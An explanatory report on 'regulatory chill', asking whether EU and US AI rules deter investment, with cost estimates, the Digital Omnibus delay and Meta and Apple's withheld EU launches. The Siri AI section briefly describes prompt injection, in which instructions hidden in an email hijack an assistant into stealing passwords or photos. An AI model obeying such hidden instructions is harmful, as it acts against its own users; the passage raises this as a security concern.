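# Regulatory chill: whether AI rules deter investment and innovation

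## What the claim says and how rules could deter firms

From December 2027, a company that wants to sell software for sorting job applications in the European Union will have to check it for bias, document how it works and register it in an EU database before the first sale. The company may comply, drop the product, sell it only in the United States, or put off the decision until it knows what the checks involve. When existing or expected rules deter lawful investment, research or product launches, critics of such rules call it regulatory chill.

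Regulatory chill refers to the loss of lawful products that someone would have built or sold under lighter or clearer rules. If a developer obeys a ban and stops selling an app that undresses people in photographs, that doesn't count as chill. Some cases are hard to classify. If a company withdraws a hiring tool because it cannot pass a bias check, critics may see a lost product, while supporters may think the rule worked.

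Business leaders often make this claim. *Europe risks startup exodus* (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026), a Reuters story from October, reported that the head of Amazon's cloud business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had warned that regulatory hurdles, funding shortages and skill gaps were prompting European startups to consider relocating. Regulation is only one of those causes, and the main difficulty in the debate is separating its effect from the others. The argument also appears in the United States, where President Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 directed at "burdensome" state AI laws (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*). Most of the evidence is still European, because the EU adopted the first comprehensive AI law.

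In international investment law, "regulatory chill" has the reverse meaning, that governments refrain from regulating because they fear claims by foreign investors. More than 3,000 investment treaties let a foreign investor bypass national courts and seek compensation from a state before a panel of arbitrators. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, describes the hypothesis that such claims will cause governments to regulate late and weakly, or to fail to regulate in the public interest at all. The tribunals cannot strike down a law, but they have held states liable for hundreds of millions of dollars and sometimes billions. Tienhaara argues that a claim can deter regulation even if the investor does not win. When the tobacco company Philip Morris brought claims against Uruguay and Australia over cigarette packaging, other governments had a reason to wait for the outcome.

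The evidence for that kind of chill is limited and mixed. One set of interviews with Canadian federal regulators found little awareness of investor claims. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* describes another set, with 51 policy insiders, mostly in Ontario. According to Tienhaara, those interviews found that ministries had changed how they make decisions. Researchers in this field have to establish what rules would have existed without the threat of claims, much as those who study AI companies have to establish what products would have appeared without the rules.

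### Three EU laws

The European debate often treats "regulation" as one thing. It usually concerns three laws, which bind different companies and ask different things of them.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. The top tier is banned. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The second tier covers high-risk systems, in sensitive uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The third tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else, which is most AI, is classed as minimal risk and has almost no duties attached.

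The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, run a quality-management system and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the law. The provider does this check itself for most of the listed uses. Outside assessors are required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed them.

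Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

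The duties start at different times. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The fines come from the amended penalties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and, for general-purpose models, from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from | Maximum fine (the higher figure) |
|---|---|---|
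| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
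| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Providers of synthetic-content generators that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties on general-purpose models apply. The main duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. If the high-risk duties have deterred any firms so far, it is because firms expected them and began preparing early.

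The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and much broader. Since May 2018 it has bound almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. Organisations must have a legal ground, such as consent, for using the data. They must collect no more than they need, and let people see, correct and in many cases erase the data held about them. Risky uses require a written impact assessment. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR affects AI because developers train models on text, images and user posts that contain personal data.

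The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that binds only the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The Commission named the first six in September 2023: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Since March 2024 they have had to open certain functions of their operating systems to rivals, stop ranking their own services above competitors' and obtain consent before combining personal data across services. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. It can be hard to tell how the DMA applies to an AI assistant built into a phone, even where the AI Act imposes few requirements on it.

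### Four ways a rule can deter a firm

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, collect four mechanisms from the literature and from policy debates.

Compliance costs can displace research. When a rule requires documents, tests and legal review, a company with limited staff and money has some of its engineers write documentation instead of improving the product. This argument assumes that the company cannot easily raise more money or hire more people. A rich company can pay for both compliance and research and accept a lower profit, while a startup with the same duty may have to give up a product.

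Fixed costs also weigh more on small firms. Suppose the paperwork for one high-risk system costs €200,000 whatever the seller's size. That is a tenth of yearly revenue for a company that takes in €2 million, and 0.0002% for one that takes in €100 billion. Some startups will never enter the market, so established companies will face fewer rivals. An older school of economics, associated with George Stigler and the University of Chicago, went further and described regulation as a way for incumbents to obstruct new entrants. The AI Act gives small firms some relief by letting them use a simplified quality-management system and capping their fines at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. For the company with €2 million in revenue, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty is therefore €60,000 instead of €15 million, though the lower cap does not reduce the cost of the paperwork.

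Checks before launch delay a company's first revenue. They also delay what it learns, since much of the improvement in software comes from watching people use it. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of medical devices in which the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the US approval process than the devices that followed it. The delay shrank when regulators issued objective guidance. The comparison applies only partly to AI, because a medical device often needs a regulator's permission, whereas the maker of a hiring tool will mostly assess itself, and a general-purpose model needs no approval before its release in the EU.

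Finally, regulatory uncertainty can make it profitable for firms to wait. They may not know what a rule will require, when it will apply or how authorities will enforce it. Under the AI Act, for example, a system can count as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" of a product, but the European Union conceded in the 2026 amendments that its original definition did not let providers determine whether their systems qualified. Enforcement can also be unclear. When the Act's ninth ban, on AI nudification tools, took effect, The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

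A small calculation shows why a firm would wait. A project costs 100, which the firm cannot recover once spent. Within a year, regulators will settle how to read a new rule. The project will be worth 150 under a lenient reading and 70 under a strict one, and the two readings are equally likely.

- Investing now yields, on average, ½ × 150 + ½ × 70 − 100 = 10.
- Waiting a year, and investing only if the reading is lenient, yields ½ × (150 − 100) = 25. Discounted at 10% for the year's delay, that is worth about 22.7 today.

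So the firm waits, although the project already looks profitable. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 15, half of the 30 the firm would lose under the strict reading, and costs only about 2.3 in postponed gains. Economists call the difference between 22.7 and 10 the option value of waiting.

If the project were certain to be worth 110, the average of 150 and 70, the firm would invest at once, since a gain of 10 today is better than the same gain a year later. If it were certain to be worth 95, the firm would never invest. The firm therefore delays a project because of uncertainty but cancels it because of cost. Clarity alone does not guarantee investment, because the firm would drop the project if regulators announced the strict reading today.

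The result depends on the size and kind of uncertainty. If the project were worth 115 under one reading and 105 under the other, the firm would invest now, because it would profit either way and waiting would only delay the income. With values of 125 and 95, it would wait, because waiting would be worth about 11.4, compared with 10 for investing now. A firm that could recover most of its 100 after bad news would have much less reason to wait. Competition, which is intense in AI, can also weaken the case for waiting. If a year's delay let rivals take enough of the market to cut the project's value under the lenient reading from 150 to below 122, investing now would again be the better choice.

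Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the harm from uncertainty one of the clearest findings in research on regulation and innovation, clearer than any effect of regulation itself. Much of their evidence comes from other fields, including nanomedicine and monetary policy, so it shows how uncertainty can harm innovation more clearly than it shows how large the harm is in AI.

### How rules can encourage firms

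Rules can also encourage investment. A hospital or bank that cannot tell a reliable AI system from a poor one may buy neither. If the law requires sellers to test their systems and answer for the results, buyers have more reason to trust those systems, and the market may grow. Common standards also help, because a company can build one version of a system for 27 countries instead of adapting it to each. And when firms expect a rule to last, they have a narrower range of outcomes to plan for and so, by the arithmetic above, less reason to wait.

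The best-known form of the argument is the Porter hypothesis, which the economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995. It holds that well-designed regulation prompts innovation that offsets some or all of the cost of compliance. Tomić and Dragičević distinguish a weak version, that regulation induces some innovation, from a strong one, that firms gain more than they lose. The weak version has some empirical support, but economists still dispute the strong one.

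Policy can also change which technologies firms develop, whether or not it changes how much they develop, according to work on directed technical change. Carbon pricing, for instance, shifted patenting from combustion engines towards cleaner technologies. By the same logic, the duty to mark AI-generated images should draw money into watermarking. That money may come out of other research, so growth in the favoured field does not show that total innovation has risen.

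### Four outcomes to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about regulatory chill comes from people measuring different things and calling all of them innovation. One is invention, the making of something new, which researchers usually count in patents. As Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge, a patent records inventive activity, not a product that anyone sells. Another is investment, the money that companies and their backers commit. Investment figures can overstate innovation, because spending reported as research may include compliance costs. A third is the founding of firms, which is hard to study because the startups that researchers can observe are largely those that survived. A fourth is availability, meaning whether people in a given place can use a product.

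A rule can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others. If a Californian company withholds a finished AI feature from Europe, availability falls there but invention does not change. If a French founder moves to New York and sells to French customers from there, France loses a firm but its customers can still buy the product. Each mechanism also mostly affects a different outcome: fixed costs affect the founding of firms, checks before launch affect availability, and uncertainty affects the timing of investment. A steady count of European patents is therefore weak evidence against the claim that rules delay launches, and late launches are weak evidence that Europeans invent less.

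## Three views of Europe's AI rules

In 2024 the United States produced 40 large foundation models (a category that includes large language models), China 15 and the EU three, according to Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*. Some people blame strict rules for Europe's gap. Others blame shortages of capital, skills and research money, which Europe would have under any AI law. A third group argues that companies can adapt to strict rules more easily than to unclear ones. The arguments overlap, and Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, has made versions of all three.

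### The case that strict rules deter

Draghi wrote *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), usually called the Draghi report, at the request of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. AI rules are a small part of the report, which also covers energy, defence, medicines and other technology. Draghi called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable", but he objected to their complexity and to the places where they may overlap or conflict. National differences make this worse, because the GDPR lets member states define their own privacy rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. A company that trains a model on personal data may have to work out what the GDPR permits in several countries and how the AI Act applies to the same data. Draghi saw a risk that European companies would miss out on early AI innovations, and described an "unavoidable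 trade-off" between stronger safeguards before launch and lighter rules that promote investment.

The report also criticizes the AI Act for placing extra duties on general-purpose models above a set threshold of computing power, which some state-of-the-art models had already passed by 2024. But lawmakers wrote those duties for the most advanced models, so it is unsurprising that some qualified, and companies that can afford to train such models can usually afford to comply.

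Draghi's broader concern was the number of rules. The report counts about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Draghi argued that only larger companies, which are often not European, can bear the combined cost, and that young companies may choose not to operate in the EU.

Some of the Draghi report's figures are weaker evidence than they look. The report counts around 13,000 acts passed by the EU from 2019 to 2024, against about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions passed by the US Congress, but it concedes that different political systems prevent a direct comparison. Only 515 of the EU's acts were ordinary legislation, and 5,713 were implementing acts, which fill in the details of existing laws. In the United States, federal agencies write much of that detail, and the US count excludes their rules. The report also cites a 2023 survey in which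 61% of companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment, but that figure covers all regulation, not just AI rules.

A year later, in the September 2025 speech, Draghi said that the AI Act's first bans had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice and Commission guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. But he wanted the EU to pause the stage covering high-risk systems "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted it to judge models after release, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks.

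Supporters of the Act answer the second proposal by defending rules that apply before harm occurs. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, explains that EU digital laws restrict companies in advance to prevent harm that may be irreversible, while American regulators tend to act once they have evidence of harm. With some AI systems, that evidence may never appear. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased program may not learn that a program was involved. The pause also has a problem, because many of a duty's drawbacks become clear only when companies have to meet it.

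### What companies have said and done

Companies had asked for a pause before Draghi did. Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* describes an open letter of June 2025 from dozens of startups and investors, including the AI video company Synthesia and the coding company Lovable. Euronews (2025) reported that in July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the model developer Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop". According to Silicon Canals, they wanted the EU to delay duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems until practical standards and guidance were in place.

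The signatories show that the complaint extends beyond American technology companies. Their letter is weaker evidence that the Act deters investment. A company that would save money from a delay has a reason to ask for one even if the Act has not changed its plans, and signing does not commit it to investing more if it gets the delay.

Meta refused that July to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The company argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Most major developers did sign, as Draghi noted in the speech. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

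Meta, Adobe and at least 70 other listed US companies have also warned investors in their annual reports that the Act is a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* (2025). Airbnb wrote that rules like the Act might affect its ability to "use, procure and commercialize" AI tools. The consulting firm Gartner warned of significant costs, and the game developer Roblox wrote that it might have to alter or restrict the AI in its products.

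Companies have little to lose by including these warnings in the risk section of an annual report. They do so partly to protect themselves, because investors cannot easily claim fraud over a danger that the company disclosed. Companies also read one another's filings, a privacy specialist told Bloomberg Government, so a warning can spread from one report to the next. The count shows that many companies' lawyers consider the Act relevant, but it does not measure how many companies changed a product or an investment because of it.

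### The dispute over compliance costs

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson describe as "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*. The Center's report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), estimated that the law, then a draft, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The total excluded effects the Center considered impossible to quantify, such as founders emigrating.

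Mueller drew on the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the Commission. They took an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each requirement would create, and estimated the time and money each task would need.

| Requirement | Estimated cost for one system |
|---|---|
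| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost for a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues reduced the estimate for 2025 by about 36% to allow for work that companies would do anyway and for what they would learn with practice. That leaves roughly €18,700, or 11% of the development cost. Assuming that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, they put the total for the global AI industry at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025.

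CEPS, the think tank whose researchers led that study, responded to Mueller in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It argued that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored the work companies already do. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

If CEPS is right about how Mueller reached the total, the €31 billion over five years falls to €3.1 billion when 10% of spending is on high-risk systems. The Commission's range gives about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. Mueller's paper also classed about 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk sectors, and that share would give almost €11 billion. CEPS rejected the 35% as well, because the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it treats software that grades students as high-risk, but not software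 that plans a school's timetable.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller gave a different account of the estimate, explaining that it included the cost of a quality-management system, the set of internal procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have. Commission staff had left that cost out because, they said, most companies that make AI already have one. Mueller agreed, however, that the debate depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament who thought the Commission had understated the costs, quoted an admission in the Commission's own study that this share was unknown.

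The quality-management system could cost a small company much more than the €29,277. Renda and colleagues estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center's figure for a small business was up to €400,000. CEPS thought Mueller had added the highest set-up cost to a year of maintenance. It replied that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system, and can then use the system for later products. But CEPS accepted that the cost matters for small firms. By its figures, a startup with no quality-management system and one €170,000 product would pay more for the system than for developing the product.

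The published totals also measure different things. Mueller's total covers five years in Europe, while Renda and colleagues' covers one year worldwide. Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice, which can be expensive. Both estimates are based on the 2021 draft, which lawmakers later changed. Even an exact compliance cost would not show how much investment the Act deters, since some companies will pay it and still invest.

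### The case that the causes lie elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags mainly because of its fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent from abroad, rather than its digital laws. Tomić and Dragičević also emphasise structural causes. The timing supports this view, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before the GDPR applied in 2018.

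Much of the evidence comes from the Draghi report, which says venture capital investors put an estimated $8 billion into AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Borowiecki, writing for the OECD, attributes part of Europe's problem to a financial system that relies on banks and is divided along national lines. Banks usually want collateral, and young software companies have little to offer because their main assets are code and staff.

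Europe's mix of industries matters too. EU firms account for 7% of research and development spending among the world's leading software and internet companies, and American firms account for 71%. European companies do more of their research in established technologies, so the region has fewer large software firms that could train engineers, buy startups or pay for expensive models.

As a share of GDP, EU governments spend about as much on research as the United States does. But only a tenth of that money goes through the EU, and national programmes are often too small to build leading research facilities. The EU's main fund for radically new technologies had €256 million in 2024, while DARPA, the American defence research agency, had $4.1 billion. The EU also produces fewer graduates in information and communications technology, 203 per million inhabitants compared with 335 in the United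 States.

Critics of the rules can accept all of this and still argue that regulation makes the gap wider. Europe was behind before 2018, so the GDPR did not create the gap, but regulation could have widened it since. A shortage of European venture capital also does not explain why Apple and Meta, which have plenty of money, launched some AI features later in Europe.

Some of the structural causes are legal. Draghi argued that Europe has little venture capital partly because its companies seek little. A startup that faces different national rules as it expands has weaker prospects and needs less money. Of 147 startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. But a lighter AI Act would not change the national company, tax and insolvency laws that help divide the market.

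### The case that uncertainty does more harm

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen accept parts of both arguments. They conclude that the GDPR probably harmed innovation, and that simple comparisons between Europe and the United States are misleading because the two differ in many other ways. But they consider uncertainty more harmful than regulation itself, partly because uncertainty can make waiting profitable, as in the earlier example.

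Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe companies that, besides waiting, lobby harder or keep their plans flexible when rules are uncertain. They suggest that uncertainty about the GDPR may partly explain why some firms moved from radical new products to small improvements. Large companies can change course more easily than small ones. The two authors therefore recommend stable national laws, predictable enforcement and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. People who blame the strictness of the rules would instead remove some duties.

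In practice, strictness and uncertainty are hard to separate. A provider worries about whether its product is high-risk because high-risk products carry expensive duties. If the duties were trivial, an unclear definition would do little harm.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen apply the same argument to President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. The order aimed to leave AI companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It created a task force to challenge state laws in court, directed the administration to evaluate those laws, and threatened to withhold a federal broadband programme's remaining money from states with onerous AI laws. In their view, the order could itself disrupt innovation. An executive order does not repeal a state law, so a company may have to either pay to comply with a law that a court could soon strike down, or ignore the law and risk that it survives.

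Supporters of the order can reply that a different AI law in every state also creates uncertainty, and that a single national rule is worth some years of litigation. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen want stable national laws too. But striking down state laws does not create a national one, which Congress would have to pass.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The campaign to pause Europe's AI rules succeeded in part. In July 2025, after the chief executives' letter, the Commission was not prepared to offer a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But that November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

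The European Commission gave practical reasons for proposing to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Member states were late in naming the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires, and the harmonised standards, technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it meets the law, were not ready. On the original schedule, companies would have had to comply before they had those specifications. The Commission therefore proposed to start the duties once standards or other support tools were available, but the starting date would then have depended on a process that companies did not control.

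The final law set fixed dates instead. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and described the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| In regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

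Industry got less than it had asked for. The chief executives had wanted a two-year pause that also covered general-purpose models, but the duties for those models began on schedule in August 2025. Some manufacturers wanted lighter duties as well as later ones. Writing for the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that makers of machinery and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules, and that no evidence of harm justified tight oversight. The final law removed overlapping requirements for machinery.

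Digital-rights groups had opposed any delay from the start. On 9 July 2025, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose postponing or reopening the Act. The *Open letter* (2025) published by EDRi, a European network of such groups, described the EU's digital laws as containing "hard-won legal protections for people" and called for full enforcement. Because of the postponement, job applicants and borrowers must wait 16 more months for the Act's checks on the systems that assess them, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply.

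Some legal scholars objected that the delay would exempt more high-risk systems from the Act's duties. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly, so a later date also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Moving the date also doesn't solve other problems. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* covers postponement alongside the complexity of technical standards, access to them and support for small firms.

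Whether postponement reduces uncertainty depends on what companies learn before December 2027. If the standards are ready early enough, providers can work out what compliance will cost before they commit money, and those that have been waiting can decide whether to invest. Until then, the postponement gives them a reason to keep waiting.

The way the EU made the change also created uncertainty. From the proposal in November 2025 until June 2026, providers could not be sure whether the high-risk duties would start in August 2026, and Parliament voted less than seven weeks before that original date. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than rivals that had counted on a delay. Some companies may now count on another delay, so the new dates will help companies plan only if they believe the EU will keep to them.

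## What the delayed launches in Europe show

The best-known examples of regulatory chill in AI are products that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld in the EU. The main disputes concerned the GDPR and the DMA, not the AI Act.

| Product | First release elsewhere | EU release | Main law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025, as a text chatbot | GDPR |
| Multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | GDPR |
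| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | DMA |
| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | None announced by mid-November 2026 | DMA |

### Meta AI and Llama

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. It planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe from late June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under the GDPR because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, asked it to delay the training. Meta agreed on 14 June 2024. It said it would not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience". The Irish regulator welcomed the pause in training but had not asked Meta to delay the assistant.

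Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its US launch. Europeans got a text chatbot in six languages, without the image generation that Americans had. Meta had not trained the underlying model on EU users' posts, so the dispute over training on those posts had not made a launch impossible, though Meta may have waited in the hope of offering a better product.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on the public posts after all and gave users a form for objecting. The Irish regulator did not stop it, and a court in Cologne refused an injunction. The GDPR had not changed since the pause, but Europe's data protection authorities had issued an opinion in December 2024 on when developers may use personal data to train models, and Meta had added safeguards. The episode fits the argument that unclear rules cause delay, since Meta went ahead once it knew more about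 how regulators would read the law.

Llama is a family of models that Meta lets other developers download. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold from the EU its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the company's concern was the GDPR rather than the AI Act. When the model came out that September, its licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although they could use products that others had built with it. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025.

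This restriction affected developers more than consumers. A European startup could not legally build on the multimodal Llama models, while an American competitor could do so and sell the result in Europe. European developers could use other downloadable models, such as Mistral's Pixtral, so the damage depended on how much better Llama was for a given job.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, images and notifications, in June 2024. Later that month it said it did not expect to release them in the EU that year, citing "regulatory uncertainties" under the DMA. Apple feared that opening its systems to other companies would compromise privacy and security. The Commission replied that gatekeepers were welcome to offer their services in Europe if they followed its rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, took Apple's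 decision as an admission that the features would disable competition.

The first Apple Intelligence features reached American iPhones in October 2024. They came to EU iPhones the following spring with the iOS 18.4 update, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). The gap of about five months probably overstates the effect of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), because many Europeans would have had to wait for their own language anyway. The first version worked only in American English, and iOS 18.4 also added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

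Apple had also withheld iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control an iPhone from a Mac, at the same time. It was still missing two years later. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* lists it among the features that Apple says it has to delay because of EU law, along with live translation on AirPods and parts of Apple's maps.

### The Siri AI dispute

On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can use information from a person's messages, emails and photos and respond to what is on the screen. The same day, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple announced that the assistant would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that autumn's software. EU users would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Developers in the EU would also be unable to test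 the new Siri features in their iPhone apps, so they would start later than competitors abroad.

The dispute is about Article 6(7) of the DMA, which obliges a gatekeeper to give other companies, free of charge, the same hardware and software features that its own services use. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) explains what this means for an AI assistant, using Google's Android as an example. People must be able to open the assistant by holding a button or saying a phrase that the phone constantly listens for. The assistant needs context, such as the contents of the screen and data from other apps, and it must be able to act in those apps, for instance by drafting a reply or booking a table. It also needs to run in the background and use the phone's processors and built-in models. A chatbot installed as an ordinary app can answer questions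 without this access, but it cannot do much of what people would expect from an assistant.

Apple had already planned a more limited opening. In March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that iOS 27 would let competing services connect to Siri, as ChatGPT already could. People would still go through Siri under that plan, whereas the DMA would let them replace it.

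#### Apple's argument

Apple objected that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would require it to give any assistant direct access to private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched. An outside assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. Apple pointed to research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an assistant that reads it may carry them out.

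Apple proposed a safeguard called the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between outside assistants and the phone's functions. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Apple said the Commission rejected this plan and every other one the company offered.

#### The Commission's answer

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and compared this to a driver asking a police officer for permission to ignore the speed limit.

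The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* also denies that the DMA stopped the launch. According to the Q&A, the law lets Apple release any product as long as others get equivalent access with the user's consent. The Commission considered an exemption illegal and thought it might entrench Apple in a new market. An official told the Financial Times that Apple had described the Trusted System Agent only as a general concept, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). The official expected Apple's plan to give Siri a head start of at least two years.

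Both sides therefore agree that Apple wanted to launch first and give rivals equal access later, which Apple calls a gradual rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. They disagree about whether Apple had a workable design, and their public statements contain too little technical detail to show who is right.

Scott Morton thinks Apple's privacy argument fails because users themselves ask an assistant to read their emails, Apple could set standards for the companies that want access, and it already relies on Google's Gemini models for Siri. The DMA also lets gatekeepers take necessary and proportionate measures to protect their systems. But consent does not solve the hijacking problem, because someone who lets an assistant read email has not agreed to let it obey a stranger's hidden instructions. Using Gemini under Apple's own controls also differs from admitting assistants that Apple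 does not run. Still, attackers could also try to hijack Siri AI, which Apple considered safe enough to release.

The Commission's treatment of Google gives Apple some grounds for complaint. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to other assistants, when Gemini was already on people's phones. The draft measures gave Google until January 2027 to provide many of the features and until July 2027 to let users choose their own wake phrases. Google could therefore keep offering its assistant while the Commission worked out the details. However, such proceedings do not decide whether a company has broken the law, and they do not exempt it from the DMA while they are under way. The Commission has since issued a decision on Android.

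#### The position in late 2026

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, and the Commission called the exchange "constructive". Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September, initially without Siri AI in the EU, as iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) had reported days earlier. Apple added more languages on 26 October, but by 18 November it had not announced a launch on EU iPhones in its newsroom. French and Spanish were among the languages due in October, so a lack of language support no longer explains why iPhone users in France and Spain are waiting.

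### What caused the delays

Comparing Macs with iPhones is the best way to test Apple's explanation. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to an assistant on either device, but the Commission has designated only the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA. Apple planned to release the same assistant in the same countries on devices the designation did not cover, including Macs. This is good evidence that the DMA was the obstacle, and that postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties would not bring Siri AI to European iPhones.

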